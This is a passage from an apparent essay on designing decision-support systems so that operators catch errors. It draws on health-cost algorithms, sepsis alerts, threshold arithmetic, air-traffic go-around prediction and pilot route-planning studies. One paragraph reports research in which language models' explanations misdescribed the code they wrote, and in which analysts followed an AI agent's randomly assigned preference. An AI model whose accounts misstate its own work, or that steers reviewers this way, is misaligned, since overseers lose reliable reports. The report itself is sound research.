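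The developer had trained the software to predict medical costs, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The scores reflected illness much less accurately. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to causes such as poorer access to care and lower trust in the health system. In a simulation that removed the difference in illness between Black and White patients with the same score, the share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

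Cost was a defensible choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, insurance claims record costs well, and similar products predicted costs too. But the choice had a large effect on the racial makeup of the highest-risk group. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

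The doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each band of scores, at the hospital's actual enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. The study does not establish whether the doctors knew that the score predicted costs, and administrative rules also affected who could enrol. Still, a doctor who thought the score measured illness would have had little reason to look for sicker patients among those with the same score.

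*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term "proxy-construct mismatch" for cases where the recorded outcome imperfectly captures what matters. Some mismatch is hard to avoid, because ideas such as health have no single measure. In a design exercise for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), data scientists working in healthcare had to predict "medical acuity" in an emergency department and could choose from five outcomes: admission to hospital, a return within three days, death in hospital, a measure of length of stay, and intensive care within 12 hours. Each is defensible, but a patient who is likely to be admitted may be at little risk of dying. A triage nurse therefore has to know which outcome a score refers to before judging whether it is too high.

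*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that a model can pass a test against one reasonable proxy even though it is really predicting something it should not. The paper therefore also considers an "impermissible" outcome, which may be a sensitive attribute such as race or just a different outcome from the intended one. For the health score, this would have meant comparing its predictions with both illness and cost.

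### When past decisions change the outcome

Even a well-chosen outcome can mislead if earlier decisions affected it. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 40 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat 80 of the 100, which reduces their risk from 40% to 10%. Eight of the treated patients deteriorate, and so do eight of the 20 untreated ones, so a model trained on all 100 records predicts a risk of 16%. That forecast is accurate under current practice, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment, which is 40%.

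Let *X* be the patient's recorded features, *Y* the recorded outcome and *Y*(0) the outcome without treatment. The model estimates the average of *Y* given *X*, but the doctor needs the average of *Y*(0) given *X*. One remedy is to train the model only on untreated patients, which gives the correct 40% in the example. This works only if some similar patients went untreated and the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If staff had chosen not to treat the 20 patients who looked healthiest at the bedside, without recording how they looked, the estimate would be too low.

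Language models now write much of the code for such systems, and that code often fails to account for this problem. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictors for child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without guidance in the prompt, the newer models produced suitable code in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the prompt stated the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of the code was suitable. For the newer models, describing the intervention and the intended use in the prompt was nearly always enough.

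The models' explanations did not reliably describe their code. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without guidance, the text mentioned that past decisions affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. People reviewing such work may not catch the problem either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. These results concern the people who build a system, not those who use it, but they suggest that if the target is not stated at the start, the system may be built around the wrong one before any operator sees an output.

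### Which inputs the system has, and when

A prediction can depend on information that will be missing when the operator most needs help. Hospital records contain doctors' actions as well as patients' symptoms, so a model can learn that patients who get certain tests tend to be ill. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, these models came close to the published performance of models that used the full record.

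An early version of the widely used Epic sepsis model had a 62% chance of scoring a patient who would develop sepsis above one who would not, based on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers excluded predictions made after there were signs that doctors were planning treatment, the figure fell to 47%, compared with 50% for guessing. A doctor who treated the score as a second opinion would have been counting their own suspicion twice, because the score relied on signs of that suspicion. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the first version's alerts had a median lead time of zero minutes in two emergency departments in 2023. The updated model does much better. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, its accuracy fell by only one to three percentage points when they counted only predictions made before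 the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

Yang and colleagues recommend specifying the patients, the stage of care, the outcome, how far ahead the system predicts and how often it updates. Developers should also establish whether each important input comes from routine monitoring or from someone's suspicion. These details help define what counts as an error. If a system predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next 24 hours, a low score for someone who develops it three days later is not a miss.

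The list of missing inputs is just as useful to operators, because it shows where they are likely to know more than the system. An air traffic controller may have heard a pilot report an engine problem that is not in any database, and a planning tool may treat a weather forecast as certain. In such cases the operator has a specific reason to doubt the system's advice.

### Error costs and the alert threshold

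Many systems calculate a probability and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, *C*<sub>false</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of a miss. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>false</sub>, because it does harm only if there is no problem. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>. The alert is the cheaper choice when

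*p* > *C*<sub>false</sub> / (*C*<sub>false</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>)

If a miss is considered 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert when the risk is above 1/20, or 5%. An operator who does not know this may see an alert for a patient with a 6% risk and conclude that the system is broken, when it is working as intended.

Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost is a standard principle in machine learning, and Elkan (2001) gives its general form in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Correct decisions can have costs too, such as treating someone who is ill. In that case, *C*<sub>false</sub> is how much more a false alarm costs than correct silence, and *C*<sub>miss</sub> is how much more a miss costs than a correct alert. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) applies this version to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that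 can lead to strokes. With assumed stroke risks of 2.5%, 3.7% and 5.5%, the best thresholds were 38%, 29% and 22%. A default threshold of 50% would have treated a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, though a miss cost about 1.6 to 3.6 times as much.

The formula works only if the probabilities match how often the problem occurs. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested language models on emergency triage and found that they separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients well, but that most gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The study therefore set each model's threshold at the value that gave the lowest total cost on reviewed cases for a given cost ratio. Two models could have different thresholds even when the clinical priorities were the same.

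A hospital has to find its threshold for the sepsis score from its own cases, because the score is not a probability. Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could get a very different balance of misses and false alarms. It is safer to specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and to work out the threshold separately for each site and each version of the model.

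### How many alerts are real

A sensible threshold can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients have a condition, and a system detects 90% of them but also raises false alarms for 5% of the others. It gives 90 real alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are real. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

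The false-alarm rate of 5% is the share of healthy patients who trigger an alert, and has nothing to do with the 5% threshold in the earlier example. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the result depends heavily on how common the condition is:

| Base rate | Real alerts per 10,000 patients | False alerts per 10,000 patients | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
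| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Real systems show the same pattern. In the two emergency departments, the first version of the sepsis model raised false alarms for only 4.7% of patients without sepsis, but 7.6% of its alerts were correct, partly because it caught only 14.7% of cases within the six-hour window. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version at the alert threshold its developer suggested as a starting point. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalisations. The model caught 62% of those cases and raised false alarms in 12.4% of the other hospitalisations. With each hospitalisation counted once, 14.5% of its alerts were correct.

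With the costs used earlier, a system in which 15% of alerts are real is still well worth having. The 90 real alerts prevent misses that would have cost 1,710, and the 495 false alarms cost 495. But this calculation assumes that operators act on every alert and that the last false alarm does no more harm than the first. A nurse who has seen five or six false alarms for each real one may respond more slowly to the next alert. A specification can allow for this by limiting the number of alerts per shift as well as setting a cost ratio.

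Muting repeated alerts can also reduce the burden, but it changes what the system can do. When researchers simulated an eight-hour mute after each sepsis alert, the model's chance of ranking a case above a non-case, counted over individual predictions, fell from 62% to 53%. They suggest that early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct. The specification should therefore include the muting rule too, because a nurse who does not know about it may be wrongly reassured when no alert appears.

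### When the system should abstain

The same arithmetic can determine when a system should leave a case to a person. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out a rule for predicting heart failure that either answers "no" automatically, answers "yes" automatically or sends the case for manual review. Its limits correspond to a penalty of 1 for a review, 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss. If *p* is the probability that the patient has heart failure, an automatic "no" has an expected penalty of 20 × *p*, which is lower than the penalty for a review only when *p* is below 5%. An automatic "yes" has an expected penalty of 5 × (1 − *p*), which is lower than the penalty for a review only when *p* is above 80%. Cases between these two limits go to a person.

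In a decision-support system a person decides every case, so the system abstains by withholding its recommendation and making clear that there isn't one. The rule also assumes, unrealistically, that reviewers make no mistakes. If their mistakes added an average cost of 1 to each case, a review would cost 2 in total, and the range for referral would shrink to between 10% and 60%. Referring a case to a person is worth less when that person is tired, rushed or short of information.

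Operators also need to know whether the system has abstained or returned a negative result. At the four health systems, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, when the sepsis model's scores are too variable to use. If the specification treats "not assessed" and "low risk" as the same output, a nurse can easily take the lack of an alert to mean that the patient is safe.

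A rule based on probabilities cannot detect every case in which the system should abstain. A model may give a patient a 2% risk even though its training data included nobody similar, and the rule would treat this as a confident "no". This is why EASA asks for monitoring of the operational design domain as well as the model's confidence. The specification has to name both grounds for abstaining because an operator would respond to them differently. A borderline case may need another test, but if a case is outside the domain, the operator has to disregard the system's output.

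## What does involving operators early in design contribute?

A specification has to list the information a system lacks and the cases it should leave to a person. Developers often do not know these. Operators know many of them from experience, but cannot simply write them down, because experts do much of their checking by habit, skip steps when they describe it, and may not recall a rare case until something reminds them. Designers have several methods for drawing this knowledge out.

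### Methods and what they yield

In a cognitive task analysis, researchers watch experts handle difficult cases or go back over past cases with them. They ask what the experts noticed, what they expected to happen next and what would have changed their minds. The researchers then record the cues and strategies behind the decisions. If experts rely on a cue, the display should show it beside the system's advice so that an operator can compare the two.

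Work domain analysis studies the work itself rather than the people doing it. The analyst maps the work's purpose, the functions that serve it, and the equipment and physical limits involved. A diverted airliner needs enough fuel to reach the airport and enough runway to stop on, whatever caused the diversion. Such limits hold even in situations nobody foresaw, so an operator can use them to reject an impossible plan without knowing how the system produced it.

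In scenario workshops, operators describe hard cases and how they would handle them. Trials of early prototypes, which can be as simple as a set of clickable pictures, show how operators read a display. The table applies each method to the imaginary diversion aid from the previous section.

| Method | What it might find | How that helps to catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive task analysis | Captains compare the flight time to the suggested airport with the time to the next two | The display puts these times side by side, so that the check takes a second |
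| Work domain analysis | No plan can work if the runway is shorter than the landing distance | Software or the crew can test every suggestion against this limit |
| Scenario workshop | When a large airport closes, the ones nearby fill up | The aid withholds its ranking in such cases, and testers use one as a seeded error |
| Prototype trial | Captains read an empty warning column as "no problems" | The display uses different symbols for "checked" and "not assessed" |

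Participatory design gives operators a share in design decisions. The *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024), from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), calls for designers and operators to design new technology together.

### Airline crews and the flight-planning testbed

*Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, by Smith, Layton and McCoy, describes an Ohio State University project that began with a cognitive task analysis of five airline crews in a simulator. The researchers then built a testbed for studying software that helps pilots and dispatchers (who plan flights from the ground) choose a new route or destination when weather, traffic or a malfunction disrupts the original plan. Because the crews took part before there was any software to try, they could influence what kind of help it would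 provide.

Only the crew has some of the information needed for replanning, such as what they see from the cockpit or hear from other aircraft, while a computer can retrieve and process other data more easily. The researchers wanted to study how the two could solve such problems together. The testbed let users explore routes on a map, see a plan's consequences and ask "what if" questions. The design ideas also included alarms for critical data and a critiquing system, which checks the operator's own plan and flags clear problems.

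These features let pilots test a suggestion as well as accept it. But Smith and colleagues don't trace each feature to something the crews did, and some may have come from the theories of planning and graphical displays they also drew on. The case shows how a task analysis can come before a design, but not how much this analysis changed the design.

### SafeOPS and the tower controllers

The records of SafeOPS, a European research project, are much more detailed. The project designed a tool to predict go-arounds, in which a landing aircraft breaks off its approach and climbs away. Go-arounds happen in about 3 of every 1,000 approaches and become dangerous when the controller has just cleared another aircraft to take off, because the two may climb into the same airspace. The pilots are busy flying, so they may not report the go-around to the controller for several tens of seconds.

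SafeOPS's *From Prediction to Decision Support* describes workshops that brought together controllers, pilots, flight data analysts and researchers. In the first workshops, at the start of the project, controllers helped to identify seven situations at two major airports in which the go-around and departure routes conflicted. *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022) reports on eleven further workshops between July 2021 and February 2022, including four-hour sessions with each of nine controllers. The researchers broke the controllers' current work down into individual actions and asked how each would change with the tool. Because the tool could not yet make live predictions, they showed animations of real traffic with predictions added.

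This analysis identified several ways a controller could check a prediction. A change in speed or descent rate on the radar can indicate a go-around, and so can a banking aircraft seen from the tower. If a crew does not read back its landing clearance, that also supports the prediction, because crews are often too busy to answer during a go-around. But these signs appear mainly once the go-around has begun, so they are less help with a false alert that arrives earlier, when the controller has to decide whether to hold the departing aircraft.

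The controllers also found faults in the display. It showed the probability of a go-around as a percentage next to the aircraft's call sign, and they warned that someone could mistake it for part of the call sign. They found the number hard to interpret, and it often would not have changed their decision. Many said they would hold the departing aircraft whether the tool gave a probability near 100% or one below 50%, although in good weather they might let it go and watch closely. Humm and Abate recommended replacing the number with a colour and a second cue such as the letters "GA", and showing only go-arounds that were very likely.

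Not every suggestion reached the next version. Controllers proposed orange for a likely go-around and red for one in progress, to match their existing conflict alerts, but the screen in the project's later simulation still showed predicted go-arounds in red.

### What the controllers' preference for few false alarms costs

The controllers wanted a tool whose alerts were reliable, and Humm and Abate accepted that such a tool would miss more go-arounds. The first version of the model already worked this way. At one airport, about 35 of every 10,000 approaches would be go-arounds. The model would flag 14 or 15 of them, miss the other 20 or so, and raise two false alarms. At the second airport, it would flag only seven or eight go-arounds per 10,000 approaches and raise one false alarm.

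A controller learns very little when no alert appears. The chance of a go-around is 0.35% without the tool, and when the tool gives no alert it is still about 0.20% at the first airport and 0.28% at the second. A controller who took the lack of an alert as a prediction that the aircraft would land could clear a departure too readily. Beller, Humm and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, recommend reviewing controllers' training for this reason. They had identified the same danger in their risk analysis, although they judged such behaviour highly unlikely.

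This is a useful product of working with operators, but it also shows that meeting their wishes can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Fewer false alarms mean fewer chances of a commission error, but the change also means more missed go-arounds and so more chances of an omission error. Controllers are no worse off than today if they keep watching every approach, but because of automation bias, that can't be assumed.

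### When the warning has to arrive

In *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023), five controllers tried out tactics for using go-around predictions in a simple simulation between June and August 2022. The study compared warnings given when the arriving aircraft was two, four or six nautical miles from the runway. These warnings were scripted, and the share of go-arounds caught comes from a separate test of the model.

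| Distance from runway | Go-arounds the model catches | After a correct warning | After a false warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 34% | No measurable benefit | No measurable cost |
| 4 miles | 21% | Wider separation and less coordination | The controller sends away an aircraft that would have landed |
| 6 miles | 8% | Wider separation, but a departure loses its slot | A departure loses its slot |

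When the warning came at two miles, the departing aircraft already had its take-off clearance, so the controllers handled the go-around much as they would have without a warning. When it came at four miles, they could still hold the departing aircraft on the runway. This cut the number of instructions and other coordinating actions from six to four. It also raised the smallest vertical gap between the aircraft while they were within three miles of each other from 48 to 1,058 metres.

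Controllers can explain why the two-mile warning comes too late. A developer who looked only at the model's results would probably choose that warning, because it catches the most go-arounds. The controllers' input is probably the clearest benefit of involving operators in SafeOPS, and it helps more with correcting a dangerous situation in time than with noticing a wrong prediction.

The simulation also exposed a problem with feedback. After a four-mile warning, the departing aircraft is blocking the runway, so the controller orders the arriving aircraft to go around whether or not the prediction was right. If the prediction was wrong, the controller may never learn that the aircraft would have landed, and a log that only counts go-arounds would record the false alert as a success. Anyone evaluating such a tool in service would have to separate go-arounds started by the crew from those ordered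 by the controller.

Beller and colleagues left out go-arounds that the tool missed, assuming these would be the same as go-arounds today. They also left human factors for later work. The simulation therefore did not test whether controllers who had grown used to the tool would react more slowly to a go-around when it missed one.

### Pilots and the Hanover problem

In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) worked with airline pilots in several rounds, starting with interviews with four professional pilots about AI in the cockpit. These pilots worried that AI would lack the judgement to depart from standard procedures in an unusual situation and would then become a burden. This concerned them more than how a model reached its answer, which researchers often assume is what users mainly want to know.

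In the next round, eight pilots discussed two clickable mock-ups of a diversion aid. One ranked the surrounding airports and recommended up to three. The other pointed out possible problems at each airport, both in normal flight and in an emergency, and left the choice to the pilot. The pilots said they prepare for diversions throughout a flight and always keep a workable plan B. They would not trust an AI system blindly, they said, but they also did not want to question every recommendation. These comments gave Zhang a reason to develop the second idea further and compare it with recommendations.

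Four more pilots then joined a focus group to prepare that comparison. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The pilots mainly influenced the test scenarios. In one, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The researchers expected pilots to choose Casablanca, the closest airport, and considered inventing a healthcare strike to make the choice harder. The focus group preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife, so the strike was unnecessary, and the aid's recommendation of Casablanca became a test of how pilots react to advice they dislike.

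A second scenario came from something that had happened to a pilot in the earlier study. Hamburg airport closes, and the aid recommends Hanover, the usual alternative. The aid does not consider traffic, and in the real event Hanover had filled up with other flights diverted from Hamburg. The focus group raised this problem without prompting, which confirmed that pilots could be expected to think of it. The researchers then gave the other suitable airports slightly worse weather to make Hanover look more attractive. Two of the four pilots tried out the study, and both asked which airports the airline would prefer, so the researchers prepared an answer to that question too.

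One pilot's experience gave Zhang and colleagues a seeded error that was plausible, hard to spot and still possible to catch. They left this gap in the aid to see who would notice it. Developers could use the same experience to improve the aid, by adding traffic data or by having the aid withhold its ranking when a large airport closes.

The main study, with 32 other pilots, also revealed checks that pilots already use. Some glanced at the flight times to confirm that the first airport on the list was much closer than the next. Others made their own choice first and then compared it with the aid's recommendation. The second habit protects better against a wrong recommendation because the pilot has already considered the situation independently.

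### How good is the evidence?

These three projects show that operators supply information that designers can use, but they do not measure how much early involvement improves error detection. None of them built one version of a system with operators and another without, then compared how many errors people caught.

The Hanover scenario comes closest, because it recorded whether pilots followed a poor recommendation, but it compared forms of advice that all came from the same design process. The result is also a reason not to assume that a design shaped by operators is safe. Pilots liked the running hints about problems at each airport, yet those who had them were still more likely to choose Hanover than pilots who had only a table of airport data.

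Medicine has a similar gap. Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025), in *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, write that researchers have mostly evaluated prototypes through interviews, in which potential users imagine how a system would change their work. They instead put 14 anaesthesia teams through a simulated crisis and gave half of them a prototype that earlier researchers had evaluated in interviews. The prototype changed how the teams communicated and gave nurses a larger part in the diagnosis, but it also caused friction between analytical and intuitive thinking. Watching people use a system can reveal effects that matter to its design. But the experiment compared teams with and without the system, so it does not show what involving users in the design contributed.

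Supporters of user-centered design often cite older successes. Humm and Abate retell the story of the B-17 bomber, whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps, because the two switches were identical and side by side. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one switch and a wedge to the other, and the mistake almost disappeared. This is good evidence for studying what operators do, but the aircraft was already in service, and the fix prevented a pilot's slip rather than helping the pilot notice a machine's mistake.

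A direct test would need several design teams with the same model and budget, some working with operators and some without. With only two teams, one might do better because its designers were more skilled. Operators who had not helped with the design would then use the finished systems on the same set of seeded errors. This would be expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid each pilot €150 for a session of about 90 minutes, and the SafeOPS researchers say they kept their simulation small because controllers are expensive and have limited availability.

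### Objections and replies

Operators may prefer a design that does not help them perform better. Zhang notes that cognitive forcing, such as making people record their own answer before they see the system's, can reduce over-reliance but is unpopular with users. A team that followed its users' preferences might remove the step that catches errors. Operators can also misjudge the consequences of an error. Some SafeOPS controllers said it was "not a real problem" if an aircraft landed after the tool had predicted a go-around. The simulation results supported their view on safety, but controllers in the simulation also turned away an aircraft that could have landed.

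Designers should treat what operators know differently from what they like. A controller's account of when a take-off clearance becomes hard to reverse is strong evidence, while the same controller's taste in colours is weaker evidence. Humm and Abate applied this distinction when they kept the recommendation for a second cue to mark a go-around, although some controllers wanted colour alone. Colour already defines most elements of the controllers' display, and a second cue makes it easier to read the colour correctly. Designers also need to watch operators use a prototype, because what operators say they would do can differ from what they do. The pilots who said they would only idle an engine after a fire alert had shut it down.

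Another objection is that a handful of experts cannot represent everyone who will use the system. If a share *s* of operators would notice a particular problem, the chance that at least one of *n* participants notices it is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With nine participants, a problem that 30% of operators would notice has a 96% chance of coming up. A problem that only 10% would notice has a 61% chance, and raising that to 95% would take 29 participants. With four participants, the chances are 76% for the first problem and 34% for the second. These figures assume that participants notice problems independently, so they are too high for Zhang's focus group, whose members all worked for the same airline.

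Small groups of operators are reasonably good at finding common problems but poor at finding rare ones, which may be the most dangerous. They are also a weak basis for deciding what most operators want. Two experts who assessed *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a cockpit guidance system based on a language model, said that experienced helicopter pilots would not use it in regular operations but that it could help train novices. A team that consulted only experienced pilots or only novices might have built a different product. Designers can partly make up for a small group by choosing participants with different levels of experience and from different workplaces, and by adding cases from incident reports. Zhang and colleagues based their engine-failure scenario on such reports.

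Consultation can also come too late to affect the most important decisions. At an early SafeOPS workshop, some users said they would be happy with a fast and reliable signal that a go-around had started. Such a signal would have been easier to build and get approved, and would not have involved uncertain predictions. The discussions also found advantages in an earlier warning, so the users' alternative was not necessarily better, but the project's proposal had already committed it to prediction.

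Knowledge gathered early in design can be lost later. In *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept*, Beller, Kurth and colleagues (2022) merged the seven situations from the first workshops into one general scenario for the simulation. This made the results easier to understand and to apply to other airports, but they acknowledge that it lost local detail. That detail can be valuable for detecting errors, because a brittle system may fail only with a particular runway layout or departure route.

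The users' request for a simpler signal led SafeOPS to recommend, in its first guideline, that developers look for solutions without AI while they are still deciding what to build. Operators can contribute to that decision only if they are consulted before the technology is specified in the funding proposal.

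## When should the system give its advice, and in what role?

The same software can help an operator at several points in a decision. The imaginary diversion aid could recommend an airport as soon as the destination closes, or wait until the captain asks. It could let the captain choose an airport and then look for faults in the choice, which would make it a critiquing system. It could also help throughout the flight by pointing out a short runway or a strong crosswind at an airport, without recommending one.

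These roles differ in how much the captain has thought about the problem before the advice appears. A captain can compare the advice with their own plan only if they made one before seeing it.

| Role | What the captain has done before the advice appears | How an error is likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending at once | Very little | The captain checks the recommended airport but not the alternatives |
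| Answering when asked | As much as the captain chooses | The captain asks first and thinks afterwards |
| Critiquing | Chosen an airport | The system lacks the relevant information, and the captain takes the lack of an objection as approval |
| Supporting each step | Followed conditions at nearby airports | A misleading hint draws attention to the wrong thing |

### The flight-planning experiment

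*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested three designs on the testbed that followed Ohio State's study of airline crews. Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each design, trained them for about an hour and a half, and gave all thirty the same four cases in the same order. In each case, an aircraft already in the air had bad weather ahead. The pilots thought aloud while they decided what the aircraft should do.

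With the sketching design, a pilot built a route by clicking points on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The on-request design added a tool that found the shortest route within limits the pilot set for turbulence, precipitation and destination. The automatic design added to these features a suggested route, displayed at the start of each case and chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and precipitation. The software was a conventional optimiser, not a learned model.

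| Design | Case 1: took the computer's route | Case 2: took the more efficient northern route | Case 3: took the computer's poor route | Case 4: took the northern route, as the computer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Automatic | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Case 3 tested pilots with a poor suggestion from the computer. The flight had left Cheyenne for San Antonio two minutes earlier, and there were scattered thunderstorms ahead. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have grown and joined. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it counted a gap on the forecast map as safe. A western route was better, but the computer would offer it only if the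 pilot had relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and precipitation.

One of the ten pilots with the sketching design chose the eastern route, compared with three with the on-request design and four with the automatic one. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues stress that the automatic design made four times as many pilots accept a poor plan as the sketching design did, a ratio based on four pilots and one. If the two designs had been equally safe, there would still have been about a 15% chance that at least four of those five pilots were in the automatic group. The counts alone are weak evidence, and the recordings of what the pilots said are more informative.

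### How early advice changed the pilots' thinking

The difference in thinking first appeared in Case 1, where no route was dangerous. All 30 pilots went north of a line of storms between Portland and the Chicago area. Nearly everyone who could get a route from the computer took that route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Six of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes stayed further north.

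Layton and colleagues trace this to a single point on the map, where pilots sketching their own route had to choose whether to keep going east or start turning south towards the destination. To choose, they zoomed in and saw that the southern leg ran close to the forecast storm, which made them consider that the forecast might be wrong. One pilot wondered what would happen "if the [storm] system moved further north". Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the other designs looked at the computer's whole route on the national map, saw that it missed the storm, and never examined that turn. The researchers had not foreseen the effect either, and remark that they had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast just as the pilots with the automatic design had.

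In Case 3 the same omission mattered, but the pilots who saw the suggestion did not simply accept it. Nine of the ten with the automatic design worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three with the on-request design. Several of the pilots who saw the eastern suggestion then produced a western route, but rejected it because they found moderate turbulence over the last third of the flight. With no other candidate, they went back to the eastern route without considering what the storms beside it might do. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

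The check they chose could hardly have exposed the error. The computer had picked the eastern route because no turbulence was forecast there, so comparing the two routes on forecast turbulence was bound to favour it. They would have found the error by asking how far to trust the forecast, but nothing on the screen prompted them to ask.

Layton and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation because they consider it too shallow to guide a designer. This is a fair point about causes, but following the poor suggestion was still a commission error. The case also complicates Skitka's account, in which people follow wrong instructions because they stop looking for other information. These pilots looked at plenty of information but tested the suggestion on the one criterion it was sure to pass. The researchers found no apparent link between flying experience and performance.

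### What the sketchers lost

Making pilots do their own planning had drawbacks. In Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm and into a headwind. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern one. Three of the four pilots had not looked at the wind map. Almost all the pilots who were given the computer's suggestion avoided this mistake. In Case 3, one sketcher went east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have. Two others each took six attempts to settle on a route.

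Sketching did not always prevent the dangerous choice either. The sketcher who took the eastern route did so without any suggestion. He chose each leg to stay away from the nearest storm and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He too said later that the western route was clearly better.

Averaged over all ten sketchers, the longer southern routes in Case 2 added about three minutes per flight. Such a small delay is worth accepting to keep aircraft from getting caught between two thunderstorms if such situations are common, but four hand-picked cases cannot show how common they are.

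The on-request design did little better than the automatic one in Case 3. Layton and colleagues describe one user who requested a route after only a brief look at the weather. He then sketched a western route and chose it, but like users of the automatic design, he had seen the computer's answer before forming his own. A system that waits to be asked may give little protection if the operator asks early.

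Case 4 shows why operators need a way to make their own plan even when the computer's suggestion is reasonable. A single storm near Dallas was drifting towards the shorter northern route. The southern route used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer, but it stayed well clear of the storm. A third of the pilots thought that was worthwhile, and neither choice was wrong.

To get the benefits of both approaches, Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer show its best route in each direction and leave the comparison to the pilot. It could also warn the pilot, or withhold a suggestion, when a route passes too close to a developing storm. They caution that pilots may then fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

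*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes an experiment testing a similar remedy in medicine. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases with a single simulated recommendation, then five with two competing diagnoses, each backed by persuasive arguments. For some participants one system offers both diagnoses, and for others two systems argue against each other. The researchers were still collecting data in 2025. Because everyone sees the single recommendations first, any improvement in the second half could be partly due to practice.

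### Dispatchers

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on both these dispatchers and 30 pilots, and concluded that a recommendation shown early in a person's own evaluation influences how that person assesses the situation and compares the options. If the system is brittle in that situation and its recommendation is poor, this can push people strongly towards a poor decision.

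The 30 pilots are almost certainly the same ones, so only the data on dispatchers are new. These data matter because dispatchers and crews working on the same flight can catch each other's mistakes. If the same early suggestion shapes how both see the weather, their judgments are less independent than they seem.

Airlines now use software of this kind. The magazine Aerospace America describes Flyways, an AI route planner that alerts dispatchers, as they plan a route, to possible improvements such as a small change that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, so they were clearly not following its advice automatically. But they may have rejected good suggestions as well as bad ones.

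### Critiquing the operator's solution

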